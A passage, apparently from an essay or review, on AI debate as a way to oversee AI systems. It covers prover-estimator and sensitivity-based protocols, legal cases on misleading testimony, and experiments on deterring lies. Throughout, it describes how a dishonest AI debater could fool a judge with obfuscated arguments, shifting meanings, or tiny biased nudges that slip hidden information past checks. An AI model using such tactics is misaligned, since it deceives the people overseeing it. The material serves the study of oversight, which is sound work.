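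The prover gains points when the estimator's new probabilities differ from its old ones in the direction the prover predicted, and loses points when they differ in the other direction. In the last round, a person's judgment replaces the new probabilities.

This lets Alice express "there is an error somewhere" as probabilities. Suppose Bob, the prover, splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither of them knows which. Alice gives each a 90% chance of being true. To score, Bob has to pick a subclaim and say in which direction her estimate is wrong. He will probably pick a true one, so her estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If he hides the error the same way again, she is off by about one point. His reward depends on the size of her error, so he gains very little. Bob now has to find a flaw in Alice's estimates, whereas the older form of debate required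 her to find the flaw in his argument.

A dishonest estimator can use the same trick against an honest prover. Suppose Alice, the prover, has a true conclusion that depends on 1,000 true subclaims. Bob, the estimator, says that exactly one of them is false, without saying which, and gives each a 99.9% chance of being true. He is completely wrong about the conclusion but off by only a tenth of a percentage point on each subclaim, so Alice would gain almost nothing by challenging him.

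The full paper, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), deals with this by requiring a stable argument. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of changing. If an argument has 1,000 subclaims and all of them have to be true, ρ is 1,000. The protocol works best when ρ is small. It multiplies the stakes by ρ in each round, so an honest prover who catches the estimator in a late round makes up for everything it lost earlier.

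An honest prover whose only arguments are unstable can still lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe stability as a condition for usefulness rather than safety, because an unstable argument for a false claim also earns little. Their guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the protocol may still get a particular question wrong. The 2026 version of their paper corrects an error in an earlier version's main theorem, caused by how that version defined stability.

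The proof shows that a good enough estimator exists but gives no practical way to build one. Its procedure improves the estimator by comparing it with the correct answers, which nobody has, so training would have to find a good estimator some other way. The proof also allows the estimator a lot of computation, with a limit that grows more than eightfold with each extra subclaim per round.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train such debaters on questions about long reading passages, using small models with one to eight billion parameters. In the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60% and the prover hardly changed. The provers often produced subclaims that had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Guan and Hou do not think this refutes the theory, because their debates were too short to test obfuscation and their models were much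 weaker than the best ones available.

Barnes, commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, admired the mathematics but did not think the protocol solved her original examples. She pointed out that the stability condition excludes any argument in which errors can build up, such as a proof that needs every step correct.

She also gave reasons to think the problem might be rarer than it first appeared. Her method for building obfuscated arguments may not work for every false claim, and the honest debaters in her experiments could perhaps have relied more on independent lines of evidence. Irving replied that later experiments had been too weak to detect the problem, so it remains unclear how often it would arise.

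Independent evidence helps. Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that a claim with enough of it always has a stable argument. But someone has to establish that the evidence is independent. Five witnesses who say the light was red provide much weaker evidence if four of them heard it from the fifth.

Another condition is that the estimator knows whatever the prover knows. In the same discussion, Irving said that two copies of one model could meet it, especially if the estimator can see the prover's reasoning. If Bob were a stronger model than Alice, he might know where the error was when she did not, and could steer the debate away from it.

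### Refusing fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) handles the same class of problems with simpler rules. Bob splits his claim into subclaims and says which of them are true. If Alice shows that his conclusion depends too heavily on individual subclaims, he loses immediately. Otherwise, she picks a subclaim at random and he must split it. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the subclaim that is left.

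Suppose Bob says that a statistical method is justified because most papers in the field support it. He says that 66 of the 99 papers are sound and support the method. If there is really no majority, at most 49 do, so he is wrong about at least 17 of his 66. If Alice checks one of the 66 at random, she has about a one-in-four chance of catching him.

Now suppose Bob claims that only 50 of the 99 papers support the method. A single false entry would leave him without a majority, so checking one paper at random might catch him only one time in 50, and Alice would have to check all 50 to be sure. If the rules set a lower limit on fragility, Bob loses without anyone checking a paper, even if all 50 support the method. Li and colleagues defend this result by arguing that people should be suspicious of any conclusion that depends on a long series of debatable judgments all being right.

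Fractional block sensitivity measures this fragility. It is also written ρ because it is equivalent to the stability measure above. Each subclaim gets a weight, and any set of errors large enough to change the conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1. ρ is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. With 66 supporting papers, at least 17 must be wrong to change the conclusion, so each can have a weight of 1/17, and ρ is 66/17, or roughly 4. With 50 supporting papers, one error is enough, so each needs a weight of 1, and ρ is 50. If the errors do change the conclusion and Alice picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight, her chance of picking a false one is at least 1/ρ.

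The chances of catching a false claim multiply over the rounds, so with a sensitivity of 4 and three rounds, Alice catches one at least one time in 64. That is far too rare to deter Bob in a single debate, but they can repeat the debate. The chance that at least one of *n* runs catches him is 1 − (63/64)ⁿ, which reaches 95% after 191 runs. If every claim splits into 99 subclaims, checking everything would mean judging 970,299 final subclaims instead of 191. A 95% chance of exposure would also deter a speaker with only a one-in-ten chance of winning honestly, since the minimum needed to deter that speaker was 89%.

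Alice needs to know how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, but not which of them are false. The guarantee also applies to each question rather than on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does.

However, the calculation treats the human judge's answers as correct by definition. If a judge wrongly rejected just one true subclaim in a hundred, an honest debater would pass all 191 runs only about 15% of the time. Allowing a few rejections would not help much, because the judge would catch a liar in as few as 1.6% of runs, close to the 1% in which they would wrongly reject an honest debater.

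If random checks are enough, the judge may not need Alice. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows that a single AI system can prove its answer to a much weaker checker if a small share of wrong judgments would not change the answer. The paper suggests making answers less sensitive to such errors by rephrasing questions or taking a majority vote among several people. But if the answer depends on every judgment being right, the checker may have to check them all.

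Their method needs a description of the whole computation in advance, whereas Li and colleagues let Bob invent his subclaims as he goes. In both methods, random checking takes over much of the role that the original proposal gave to an opponent who could see the lie. An opponent is most useful when an argument is fragile and she knows where it is wrong, as Alice did with the primes.

Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better under the same assumptions. If the best way of splitting a claim has sensitivity ρ in each of *d* rounds, reaching the right verdict with probability 1 − ε takes at least (1 − 2ε) × ρᵈ judgments. For 95% reliability, that is 58 judgments in the example with sensitivity 4 and three rounds, and 900 in the 1,000-step argument. This total includes Alice's predictions of what a person would say, so writing the argument out in full saves the judge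 time by giving the work to Alice.

The proof treats human judgment as a black box, meaning that a debater can get answers to questions but cannot see how people reach them. The proof also allows any pattern of answers, so Alice cannot use experience to guess where errors are likely. If she knew that Bob's arguments usually go wrong when he discusses clocks, she might need far fewer checks.

Older results in computer science avoid such limits by using the code of the computation being checked, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could do this with human judgment. Chen and colleagues describe another exception, in which a single query is enough because the answers follow a simple algebraic formula, but nobody has shown that human judgments follow such a formula.

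### Thirty false claims in five minutes

In ordinary arguments, the problem is more often that one speaker makes false claims faster than the other can answer them. In January 2013 the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini remarked that refuting bullshit takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. According to the Wikipedia entry quoted in the blog post *bullshit asymmetry principle* (2019), he had just read Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* and was watching former prime minister Silvio Berlusconi and the journalist Marco Travaglio attack each other on a talk show. The remark spread after a picture of a talk he gave in May 2014 appeared on Twitter.

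"An order of magnitude" means about ten times, but this is not a measured ratio. The newsletter *Brandolini's Law* calls the remark a general observation rather than an empirical fact, and instead makes the weaker claim that bullshit often takes more energy to refute than to create.

If a false claim takes ten times as long to refute as to make, equal time limits let a liar make more claims than an opponent can answer. Suppose Bob needs 10 seconds to make a false claim, Alice needs 100 seconds to refute one, and each has five minutes. Bob can make 30 claims and Alice can refute three. The other 27 count against Alice if the judge penalises unanswered points, as in competitive debating.

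Under the rule that one flaw is enough, Alice needs only one refutation and has time for three, so making more claims now hurts Bob. Suppose she has a one in ten chance of having the evidence to refute any given false claim. A single lie then gets past her 90% of the time, but with 30 unrelated lies, there is a 96% chance that she can refute at least one. She still has to choose the right one to attack, but this should not be difficult if she knows what evidence she has.

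The rule helps much less against an obfuscated argument, because Alice could win by showing one flaw but cannot find it. A debater who expects the judge to apply the rule therefore has a reason to replace 30 quick lies with one long argument with a well-hidden error.

Punishing a speaker for any false statement is also hard on honest people who have a lot to say. If each of Alice's statements has a 1% chance of being mistaken, she makes at least one mistake in 26% of 30-statement speeches. A debater can reduce this risk by saying less, but a witness who has to answer 300 questions can't, and at the same error rate would make at least one mistake 95% of the time. The judge would then have to separate the witness's lies from mistakes, which takes longer than showing that a statement is false.

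Bob might also present his 30 claims as weak clues that are convincing only together. Irving and colleagues responded to this problem by making debaters state their confidence in each point, but Barnes and Christiano found that this can reward overconfidence. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and Alice says 98% while Bob says 99.99%. If the debater who gave the actual outcome the higher probability wins, Bob wins 98% of the time.

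They therefore scored debaters by the logarithm of the probability each had given to the right answer. Bob scores 0.02 points more than Alice when the claim is true and 5.3 fewer when it is false, so he does worse on average.

A dishonest debater can also waste time. In Barnes and Christiano's experiments, dishonest debaters gave imprecise answers and steered the discussion away from their weak points. The researchers responded by making each side list separate claims, so that an opponent could object to one of them and the debate would continue from there.

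If the rules picked a debater at random to choose the next topic, a dishonest one could keep returning to the same question, and the debate might never reach anything the judge could settle. Barnes and Christiano therefore deducted a small part of a debater's score each time that debater chose the next topic. If neither debater was willing to lose the points, the debate ended.

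## Misleading statements that contain no provable lie

A speaker who expects opponents to expose lies can become honest, or can mislead people without saying anything an opponent could prove false. A misleading statement here means one that is true, or too vague to be false, but that the speaker hopes will create a false belief. Suppose the cyclist's lawyer asks the driver whether the light was red when he crossed the line, and he answers, "It was green as I came up to the junction." His answer is true, but the light changed just before he reached the line.

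The earlier formula shows why misleading without lying is attractive. If a driver has a one-in-ten chance of winning honestly, a penalty worth four wins can deter him from lying. But a misleading answer that wins three times in ten and carries no penalty triples his chance of winning, however heavily the court punishes lies.

### Samuel Bronston's Swiss bank accounts

Samuel Bronston made films in Europe through a company he owned outright, which had 37 bank accounts in five countries in 1962. Two years later the company sought an arrangement with its creditors, and in June 1966 a lawyer for one of them questioned Bronston under oath. The lawyer asked whether he had any accounts in Swiss banks, and Bronston said no. When the lawyer asked whether he ever had, Bronston replied, "The company had an account there for about six months, in Zurich."

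Both answers were true, but Bronston had also held a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years, with deposits and cheques totalling more than $180,000. Prosecutors charged him with perjury, arguing that he had talked about the company to make the lawyer think he had never had a personal account. The trial judge told the jury that it could convict him for an answer that was not literally false if it amounted to a false statement in context. The jury convicted him, and a divided appeals court upheld the conviction.

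In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed Bronston's perjury conviction. Chief Justice Warren Burger accepted that people in casual conversation might reasonably take Bronston's answer as a denial, and that Bronston may have intended it to evade the question. But the perjury statute punishes a witness who states something he does not believe, and Burger would not extend it to something a witness only implies.

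Burger also thought one more question would have solved the problem. The lawyer had asked about Bronston and should have noticed that the answer was about the company. "The burden is on the questioner to pin the witness down," Burger wrote. Nervous or confused witnesses often give answers that don't address the question, and he worried they would be afraid to testify if a jury could convict them for seeming to mislead.

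The trial judge had given the jury the example of a witness who entered a shop 50 times but says he entered it five times. Burger doubted that this answer was even technically true. He added that it fits the question, so nothing about it would prompt a lawyer to ask again. By this reasoning, the law can excuse Bronston's kind of evasion because an alert lawyer can spot it.

But a lawyer can't always tell which question they have failed to ask. The defendant in *United States v. B Laikin* (1978) probably realised that the government wanted to know whether he remembered a remark about some properties "not being around too long", which may have been a veiled reference to arson. The government had not asked him precisely that, and the court, following *Bronston*, held that he did not have to answer an unasked question.

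Fraud law is stricter than perjury law. A seller who creates a false impression by selecting true facts can be guilty of fraud. Burger explained that this is because the seller chooses what to mention, whereas the lawyers and the judge largely control what a witness discloses in court. A debater in the AI game also chooses its own claims, so this reason for leniency toward witnesses applies less to debaters.

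### Judging an answer by what it conveys

In a 1990 article, the law professor Peter Tiersma objected to the ruling. López (2021) explains in *Did Samuel Bronston Commit Perjury?* that Tiersma relied on the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that listeners assume a speaker is trying to be truthful, relevant, informative and clear. The company's account has no bearing on whether Bronston had one himself, so his answer is relevant only if it means "No, but the company did," and Bronston was counting on the lawyer to infer the "no".

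People in courtrooms rely on such assumptions all the time. If a witness with four children says "I have three children", the sentence is literally true, since anyone with four children has three, but López expects that the witness would face a perjury charge if the number mattered. Tiersma's examples include *People v. Meza* (1987), in which a court clerk introduced the defendant to prospective jurors and asked whether they knew him. The defendant's brother-in-law, who was among them, said nothing and was convicted of perjury.

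López thinks juries could rely on their knowledge of English and would not have to guess at a witness's intentions, as Burger had worried they would. If someone asks "Do you own a Honda?" and you reply "My wife owns a Honda", the reply makes sense after an unspoken "no" but not after an unspoken "yes". On this view, Bronston's answer likewise contains an unspoken "no", which was false.

The main difficulty is that witnesses and opposing lawyers are not cooperating. According to López's *The Whole Truth?* (2023), Tiersma himself, in later work with Lawrence Solan, argued for keeping perjury narrow because the lawyer chooses the questions and the witness has to answer them. López also notes that American federal law still limits perjury to actual statements, and warns that researchers do not understand interpretation well enough to predict what a broader law would do.

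Precise questions can also help an evasive witness. *Did Clinton Lie?* (Tiersma, 2004) discusses President Bill Clinton's testimony in Paula Jones's sexual harassment suit. When her lawyers asked whether he had ever been alone in the Oval Office with Monica Lewinsky, a former White House intern, he recalled one or two times when she brought him papers. This was apparently true but incomplete, since they seem to have been alone there ten to fifteen times.

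Jones's lawyers also gave Clinton a written definition of "sexual relations". Tiersma argues that this allowed him to parse the definition word by word, as a tax lawyer might read the tax code, which people rarely do with speech. The term was also ambiguous when left undefined. Only about 40% of some 600 students surveyed said they would describe oral sex as having "had sex". Tiersma thought that Clinton surely meant to mislead his questioners, but found it harder to say that he had answered such a vague question falsely.

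### True claims and shifting meanings in AI debate

Researchers at OpenAI ran into both tactics when they had people debate physics problems. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes early debates from late 2019 on puzzles such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. Dishonest debaters often broke the problem down in the wrong way and then made claims that were each true but together led to the wrong answer.

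The rule that one exposed flaw is enough doesn't help if none of the claims has a flaw. Suppose Bob makes three true claims: the light was green ten seconds before the crash, a green light at that junction lasts thirty seconds, and the van was keeping to the speed limit. He leaves out that the light had already been green for 25 seconds by then, so it stopped being green five seconds before the crash. If Alice has to dispute one of his claims, she loses, because all three are true.

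Barnes and Christiano addressed this with what they called "meta-debate", in which each round includes an extra question about which answer is better, given the claims made so far. Alice can dispute Bob's answer to that question and show that his three facts are compatible with a red light. Bob then has to defend the implication, which is close to what Tiersma wanted for witnesses.

Vague claims are harder to deal with because their meaning can change during the debate. In one debate, the dishonest side argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and pushes aside more water, so water spills out of the tub. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and the air inside it.

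If "iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water as it sinks, but the tub doesn't overflow, because water fills the space the air has left. If "iceberg" includes the air, displacing more water would make the tub overflow, but the iceberg doesn't displace more. The debater can therefore defend each half of the argument by switching to the meaning that makes it true. This trick resembles the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged.

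The honest debater can try to point out the switch, but Barnes and colleagues found that this did not work reliably when debaters had only 250 characters for an argument. The judge also could not simply penalise vague statements, because honest debaters inevitably make them too.

### Questioning a saved copy

Developers can save a copy of an AI debater each time it makes a statement, which is not possible with a human witness. The debater's opponent can question the copy later, when the copy has no information about which part of the argument is under attack. Several copies can also answer the same question without being able to coordinate.

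Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. Suppose Bob claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). He says three are no greater than 5 and two are "between 5 and 10". Alice asks a saved copy of Bob whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5.

- If the copy says no, Bob's second count is wrong, because the only prime left in that range is 7.
- If it says yes, both counts are right, but Bob has counted 5 twice, so they do not add up to five different primes.
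- If some copies say yes and others say no, Alice can show the judge the contradiction.

With the copies, Bob has to settle on a definition before he knows whether Alice will attack the second count or the total. Without them, he could wait for her attack and then choose the definition that suited him. Barnes and colleagues hope that if the copies refuse to answer, Alice can rephrase her question and then quote the refusals as evidence that Bob is being evasive.

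The rules let Alice ask about ten times and show the judge whichever answer she likes. If each copy were equally likely to say yes or no, the chance of ten identical answers would be one in 512. The judge sees only the answers a debater quotes, so the extra questions take little of the judge's time.

Nobody can copy a human debater, so when Bob's answer surprised Alice, Barnes and colleagues had the two return to the round in which he had made the claim. Bob then committed to one meaning, and they replayed the debate from there. This depended on good faith, because a losing debater could otherwise keep returning to earlier rounds.

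In theory, questioning copies of the opponent lets debate settle a larger class of problems than the original game, but the proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Questioning does not solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, because Bob can answer consistently without knowing where his error is. Barnes and colleagues also suspected that training might be unstable, because a debater would benefit from being predictable to its own copies but unpredictable to its opponent, which in self-play is another copy of the same model.

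### When questioning discredits an honest witness

The American evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore called cross-examination "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". Fluet and Lanzi (2026), in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, quote this alongside the legal historian John Langbein's reply that it was "nothing more than an article of faith". The judge Marvin Frankel warned that a skilled cross-examiner can use tricks to make a truthful witness look like a liar. Wigmore had acknowledged the same danger.

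Saved copies do not remove the danger. Suppose Alice is honest, but each of her copies has a 1% chance of giving a careless answer. If Bob asks ten times, he has about a 10% chance of getting at least one answer to use against her. A commenter on Barnes and colleagues' post raised a related problem with a version for two-person teams, where a debater might ask a question so obscure that two honest teammates would answer it differently.

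In Fluet and Lanzi's economic model of cross-examination, nobody can forge evidence, but either side can omit evidence that hurts it. Questioning gives the court some indication of whether a witness has omitted something, but never certainty. The cross-examiner chooses the questions most likely to make the witness look bad.

In a simplified example, 100 plaintiffs present evidence good enough to win, but 20 of them should lose because they are hiding something. Without cross-examination, the court makes 20 errors. A cross-examiner wants to discredit as many plaintiffs as possible, so they make the questions harsher until a poor performance is only just enough to change the court's mind. At that point, about half of those who perform poorly are honest. If the questioning catches 15 of the 20 who are hiding something, it also discredits 15 honest plaintiffs. The court still makes 20 errors,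 because it rules for the 5 who weren't caught and against the 15 honest plaintiffs.

Cross-examination then makes decisions worse overall, because people have less reason to look for evidence if a cross-examiner is likely to discredit it. Fluet and Lanzi's remedy is re-examination, in which the witness's own lawyer asks further questions so the witness can explain. Suppose re-examination restores the credibility of 12 of the 15 honest plaintiffs and 5 of the 15 who were hiding something. The court now wrongly finds for 10 plaintiffs and against 3, making 13 errors instead of 20.

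In the full model, cross-examination followed by re-examination minimizes errors given the evidence the plaintiff has found. It does not fully restore the incentive to look for evidence, so the overall effect can still be helpful or harmful. The model is theoretical, and Fluet and Lanzi note there is little evidence on how well cross-examination works in real courts.

Their result suggests that a debater whose copies have contradicted each other should have a chance to explain why. Barnes and colleagues' rules give an honest debater some chance to do this by letting debaters object to each other's arguments, but all of its objections in a round must fit into 250 characters.

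### Winning while conveying something else

An opponent has little reason to challenge a misleading implication that does not affect who wins. Holland and colleagues imagine a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. One debater proves that it is, but chooses evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage. The judge reaches the right verdict but may also form a view about the cause, which was not the question being debated.

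They also give an example in which a computer has to find any one of several marked entries in a long list, and three-quarters of the marked entries are in one half. If the computer searches at random, its answer is always correct, and three-quarters of the time it comes from that half. A correct answer therefore also gives a clue about where the other marked entries are.

Holland and colleagues analyse the later debate protocol, in which an opponent can stop the debate by challenging a single step. In the version they use, one debater reports the probability of each step of a computation. The judge can only estimate those probabilities by sampling, so the rules have to tolerate small errors. A debater can exploit this by making every report slightly too high if some hidden fact is true and slightly too low if it is false.

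If a computation is not very sensitive to errors (*K* = 1 in their notation), a nudge of less than 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points, hardly affects the debater's chance of winning. Each nudge conveys almost nothing, but the information adds up. If a coin came up heads either 50.04% or 49.96% of the time, 5.76 million tosses would reveal the direction of the bias with a probability of about 98%. Holland and colleagues prove that the information conveyed grows at least in proportion to the number of steps and the square of the nudge, until it reaches a limit set by how uncertain the hidden fact was. This requires steps with uncertain outcomes, because a predictable step leaves little room for a nudge.

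One proposed remedy is to let the opponent challenge the average error over many recent steps as well as the error in a single step. Honest errors tend to cancel out over time, while nudges in the same direction do not. To catch nudges of 1/2,400, the opponent has to look back over at least 256 steps. With this check, a debater who does not nudge wins at least 60% of the time when its claim is true, while one who nudges by that much wins less than 1% of the time. But the judge has to do more checking, and catching a nudge half as large takes four times as many steps. The guarantee covers only nudges that persist in one direction.

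Holland and colleagues show that a protocol can secure the right verdict without controlling what else the judge learns, but not that a debater can use this freedom to win with a false answer or to deceive anyone. The nudges in their proof reveal the truth about the hidden fact. Holland and colleagues mention that a debater could instead try to create a false belief about it, but they do not analyse this.

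Lying is also a matter of degree. The debater in the bridge example says nothing false, while one that nudges its reports knowingly gives numbers that are slightly wrong, but too close to the truth for the judge to penalise. Holland and colleagues measure how much information the transcript contains, whether or not the judge notices it. A person would almost certainly miss a bias of 0.04 percentage points spread over millions of steps, although a computer program designed to look for it could detect it. The researchers did not test whether a trained model would adopt the nudging strategy.

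## Experiments on lying under the threat of exposure

After a real trial, it is often unclear who lied, so it is hard to tell whether the threat of exposure made anyone more honest. Experimenters avoid this problem by giving participants a fact, letting them earn money by misreporting it, and varying how likely exposure is and how severe its consequences are.

### Two experts with opposed payoffs

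*Nothing But the Truth* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2008) reports an experiment with 324 students that resembles a very short AI debate. The students answered two-choice mathematics problems from the SAT, an American university entrance test, gaining 50 cents for each right answer and losing the same amount for each wrong one. For every problem, the experimenters picked two students at random to act as experts, showed them the correct answer, and had each recommend "a" or "b" to the rest.

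One expert gained 50 cents for each listener who answered correctly and lost 50 cents for each who answered wrongly. The other had the opposite payoffs. Listeners knew that one expert was on their side, but not which one. A lie that moved one listener from the right answer to the wrong one was worth $1 to the second expert, because it turned a loss of 50 cents into a gain of 50 cents. With the usual 11 listeners, a lie that fooled all of them was worth $11.

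Boudreau and McCubbins then added threats. In some conditions, an expert who lied always paid a penalty of $1, $5 or $15. In others, the experimenters checked the experts' statements, either every time or half the time, and replaced any false statement with the correct answer before the listeners saw it. Some of these conditions also fined liars $1 or $2, but only if a check took place. The table compares experts under each threat with experts who faced none.

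| Threat | Change in the chance of telling the truth (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Certain penalty of $1 | +41 |
| Certain penalty of $5 | +45 |
| Certain penalty of $15 | +44 |
| Checks half the time, no fine | +5 (not significant) |
| Checks half the time, $1 fine | +41 |
| Checks half the time, $2 fine | +35 |
| Checks every time, no fine | +22 (not significant) |
| Checks every time, $1 fine | +46 |

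When the experimenters checked every statement and charged $2 for a lie, every expert told the truth.

Checking alone did not significantly increase honesty, but the experimenters corrected lies without telling the listeners, and the liars lost neither money nor credibility. If the experimenters checked half the time, an expert could gain by lying and had nothing to lose, and if they checked every time, the expert had no financial reason to prefer either answer. Public exposure is different because a jury that sees a driver caught lying about a traffic light may stop believing him about his speed.

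The effect of the small fines is harder to explain. With checks half the time and a $1 fine, a lie cost an average of 50 cents and earned the same amount for each listener it would fool. A lie was profitable if it would fool at least two listeners, yet honesty rose by 41 points. Boudreau and McCubbins point out that an expert who thinks a problem is easy may tell the truth to avoid the fine, since few listeners would believe a lie. The experts may also have taken the fine as a sign that they were not supposed to lie.

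The $1 penalty did about as well as the $15 one, but this comparison is imprecise because the estimates come from 492 statements spread over 11 conditions. The 95% confidence interval for the $1 penalty runs from 15 to 67 points.

### Arguments that helped listeners without stopping lies

Another version of the experiment let the experts argue, which made it closer to AI debate. Each expert could recommend an answer and give up to three reasons for it, either choosing from a list of good and bad reasons or writing their own. The experts could reply to each other, and the listeners then read a transcript.

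The expert paid for right answers always told the truth. The expert paid for wrong answers always lied, despite the prospect of a reply from an informed opponent. Hearing the experts argue still helped the listeners, whose chance of answering correctly was 44 percentage points higher than that of students who worked alone. When the experts gave recommendations without reasons, the increase was 14 points and may have been due to chance.

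This fits the break-even formula, because the expert paid for mistakes had almost no chance of doing well honestly.

Even without arguments or the threat of exposure, some experts who were paid when listeners made mistakes told the truth. Both experts lied about the same problem only twice, so recommendations that matched were usually correct. Listeners apparently realised this, although in theory they had no reason to trust either expert.

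### Audits and fines in a die-roll game

Laske (2018), in *Essays in Behavioral and Experimental Economics*, reports experiments she ran with Silvia Saccardo that varied the chance of exposure and the penalty separately. Participants came from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. A "sender" saw the result of a ten-sided die roll and sent a message about it to a "receiver", who then guessed the number. The sender started with $10. If the receiver guessed correctly, the sender got $5 more and the receiver got $15. If the receiver guessed wrong, the sender got $15 more and the receiver got $5.

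The receivers did not know these payoffs, so they had little reason to suspect a lie. If the receiver believed the message, the sender ended up with $15 after telling the truth and $25 after lying. In most conditions, the experimenters told senders that they would audit some messages. A liar they audited lost either half or all of the $25.

The table shows the average payoff from a lie that the receiver believed, and how many senders lied. Each sender saw only one combination of audit chance and fine, and made one decision.

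| Chance of an audit | Average from lying, half lost | Senders who lied | Average from lying, all lost | Senders who lied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $24.38 | 32% | $23.75 | 25% |
| 10% | $23.75 | 33% | $22.50 | 19% |
| 25% | $21.88 | 34% | $18.75 | 23% |
| 50% | $18.75 | 34% | $12.50 | 23% |

Since honesty earned $15, lying paid in seven of the eight conditions. To make lying unprofitable, the chance of an audit had to exceed 40% under the heavier fine and 80% under the lighter one.

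Receivers were less trusting than this calculation assumes, as only 65% followed the message. An honest sender therefore sometimes got the larger payment by accident, which raises the average payment for honesty to $18.50. If the other receivers picked at random from the remaining numbers, a lie averaged $24.61 before any fine. Lying then still earned clearly more than honesty in five conditions and less in one. It earned about the same in the other two, where senders faced either a 25% chance of losing everything or a 50% chance of losing half. But the senders could not know how many receivers would believe them.

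Without audits, 52% of senders lied. A 5% chance of losing half their earnings cut this to 32%, although it reduced the average profit from a lie by only about 60 cents. Across all audit probabilities, 33% of senders lied under this fine and 23% under a heavier one. Raising the chance of an audit from 5% to 50% had no detectable effect under either fine.

Lying had the same average payoff, $18.75, in two of the conditions. But 34% of senders lied when they faced a 50% chance of losing half, and 23% lied when they faced a 25% chance of losing everything, so they evidently were not calculating average payoffs.

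Senders did respond to the odds of an audit when they could compare different odds. In another version of the experiment, 191 senders made a decision for each of the four audit chances. Under the lighter fine, lying fell from 44% at the lowest chance to about 18% at the highest, and under the heavier fine it fell from 20% to 3%. Laske suggests that people find it hard to judge whether a single stated probability is large or small, but can easily see that losing everything is worse than losing half.

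The usual view is that certain punishment prevents crime better than severe punishment. The Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria argued this in 1764, and most of the field studies that Laske reviews link larger police forces to less crime but find weaker effects from harsher sentences. Earlier laboratory experiments also found that people respond to the chance of detection, but their participants compared several probabilities or made repeated decisions.

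### Twenty rounds with feedback

Laske and Saccardo had 929 people play the game for 20 rounds. Senders knew the chance of an audit from the start, and it stayed the same throughout. After each round, senders in the audit conditions learned whether they had been audited. At the end, the experimenters picked one round at random to determine the payment.

| Fine | Chance of an audit | Lied in round 1 | Lied in rounds 2–20 |
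|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 40% | 41% |
| Half of earnings | 5% | 33% | 30% |
| Half of earnings | 50% | 31% | 19% |
| All earnings | 5% | 17% | 16% |
| All earnings | 50% | 19% | 12% |

In the first round, senders again responded to the fine but not to the odds of an audit. From the second round on, they lied less when audits were frequent. The feedback gave them no new information about the odds, so experiencing audits seems to have affected them in a way that reading about them had not.

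Senders with a 5% chance of an audit did not lie more as the rounds went on, even though more than a third of them could expect to get through all 20 without one. Laske had also expected these senders to lie more as they discovered how rarely audits happened.

### Fines of uncertain size

A witness considering a lie usually can't know what the punishment would be. Agranov and Buyalskaya (2021), in *Deterrence Effects of Enforcement Schemes*, studied this kind of uncertainty with 424 students in San Diego. Each student decided what number to report for each of five possible cards, numbered 1 to 5. A computer then selected one card, and the student earned $2 times the number reported for it.

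One group faced no checks. The others faced a 20% chance of a check, with one of four descriptions of the fine for lying:

- exactly $5
- either $3 or $7, with equal chances
- at least $3
- at most $7

The last three groups actually faced the same fines, so the average fine was $5 in each group. Lying remained profitable. A student with a 3 could earn $6 by reporting it honestly, or $9 on average after fines by reporting a 5.

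Overall, only the "at least $3" wording reduced lying significantly compared with no checks. The exact $5 fine had no detectable effect. All four descriptions reduced lying among students with a 4, who had the least to gain from it. None made much difference among students with a 1, who had the most to gain. The "at least $3" wording had the clearest effect among students with cards in between.

Agranov and Buyalskaya ran a second experiment to find out why. About half the participants expected their own fine to be higher than the average. Those who expected a higher fine lied less, and the "at least" wording led people to expect higher fines than the "at most" wording did.

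These results don't show that vagueness deters lying in general. Across all the cards, the difference between the "at least" and "at most" wordings could have been chance. When Laske and Saccardo told senders only that a liar would lose "some" of their earnings, lying did not fall any further. Perjury statutes usually state a maximum sentence, which is closest to the "at most" wording, but a possible five years in prison may affect people very differently from a possible $7 fine.

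### Politicians and fact-checkers

In *The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites*, Nyhan and Reifler (2014) tested whether politicians would be more accurate if reminded that false public statements put their reputations at risk. The study covered 1,169 state legislators in nine American states before the November 2012 election.

Nyhan and Reifler sent a third of the legislators three letters. These said that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact was active in their state, warned that a bad rating could damage their reputation and chances of re-election, and included examples of its worst rating, "pants on fire". Another third received letters that mentioned only a study of politicians' accuracy, and the rest received nothing. The last two groups behaved similarly, so the researchers combined them.

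By election day, PolitiFact or the news media had questioned the accuracy of 5 legislators who got the warning (1.3%) and 22 of the others (2.8%). At the others' rate, the warned group would have had 11 cases, so the estimated effect amounts to six legislators. Three more cases in the warned group would have halved it. The main result was statistically significant (*p* = 0.028) only on a one-sided test, which checks for a reduction and ignores a possible increase. A simpler one-sided test gave a *p*-value just under 0.07.

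The study also measured lying indirectly, by counting public criticism. A legislator can be criticized for an honest mistake, and many false statements by state politicians probably go unnoticed. The warned legislators received as much news coverage as the others, so they had not simply gone quiet. They may have made fewer specific claims, a possibility Nyhan and Reifler left for later research.

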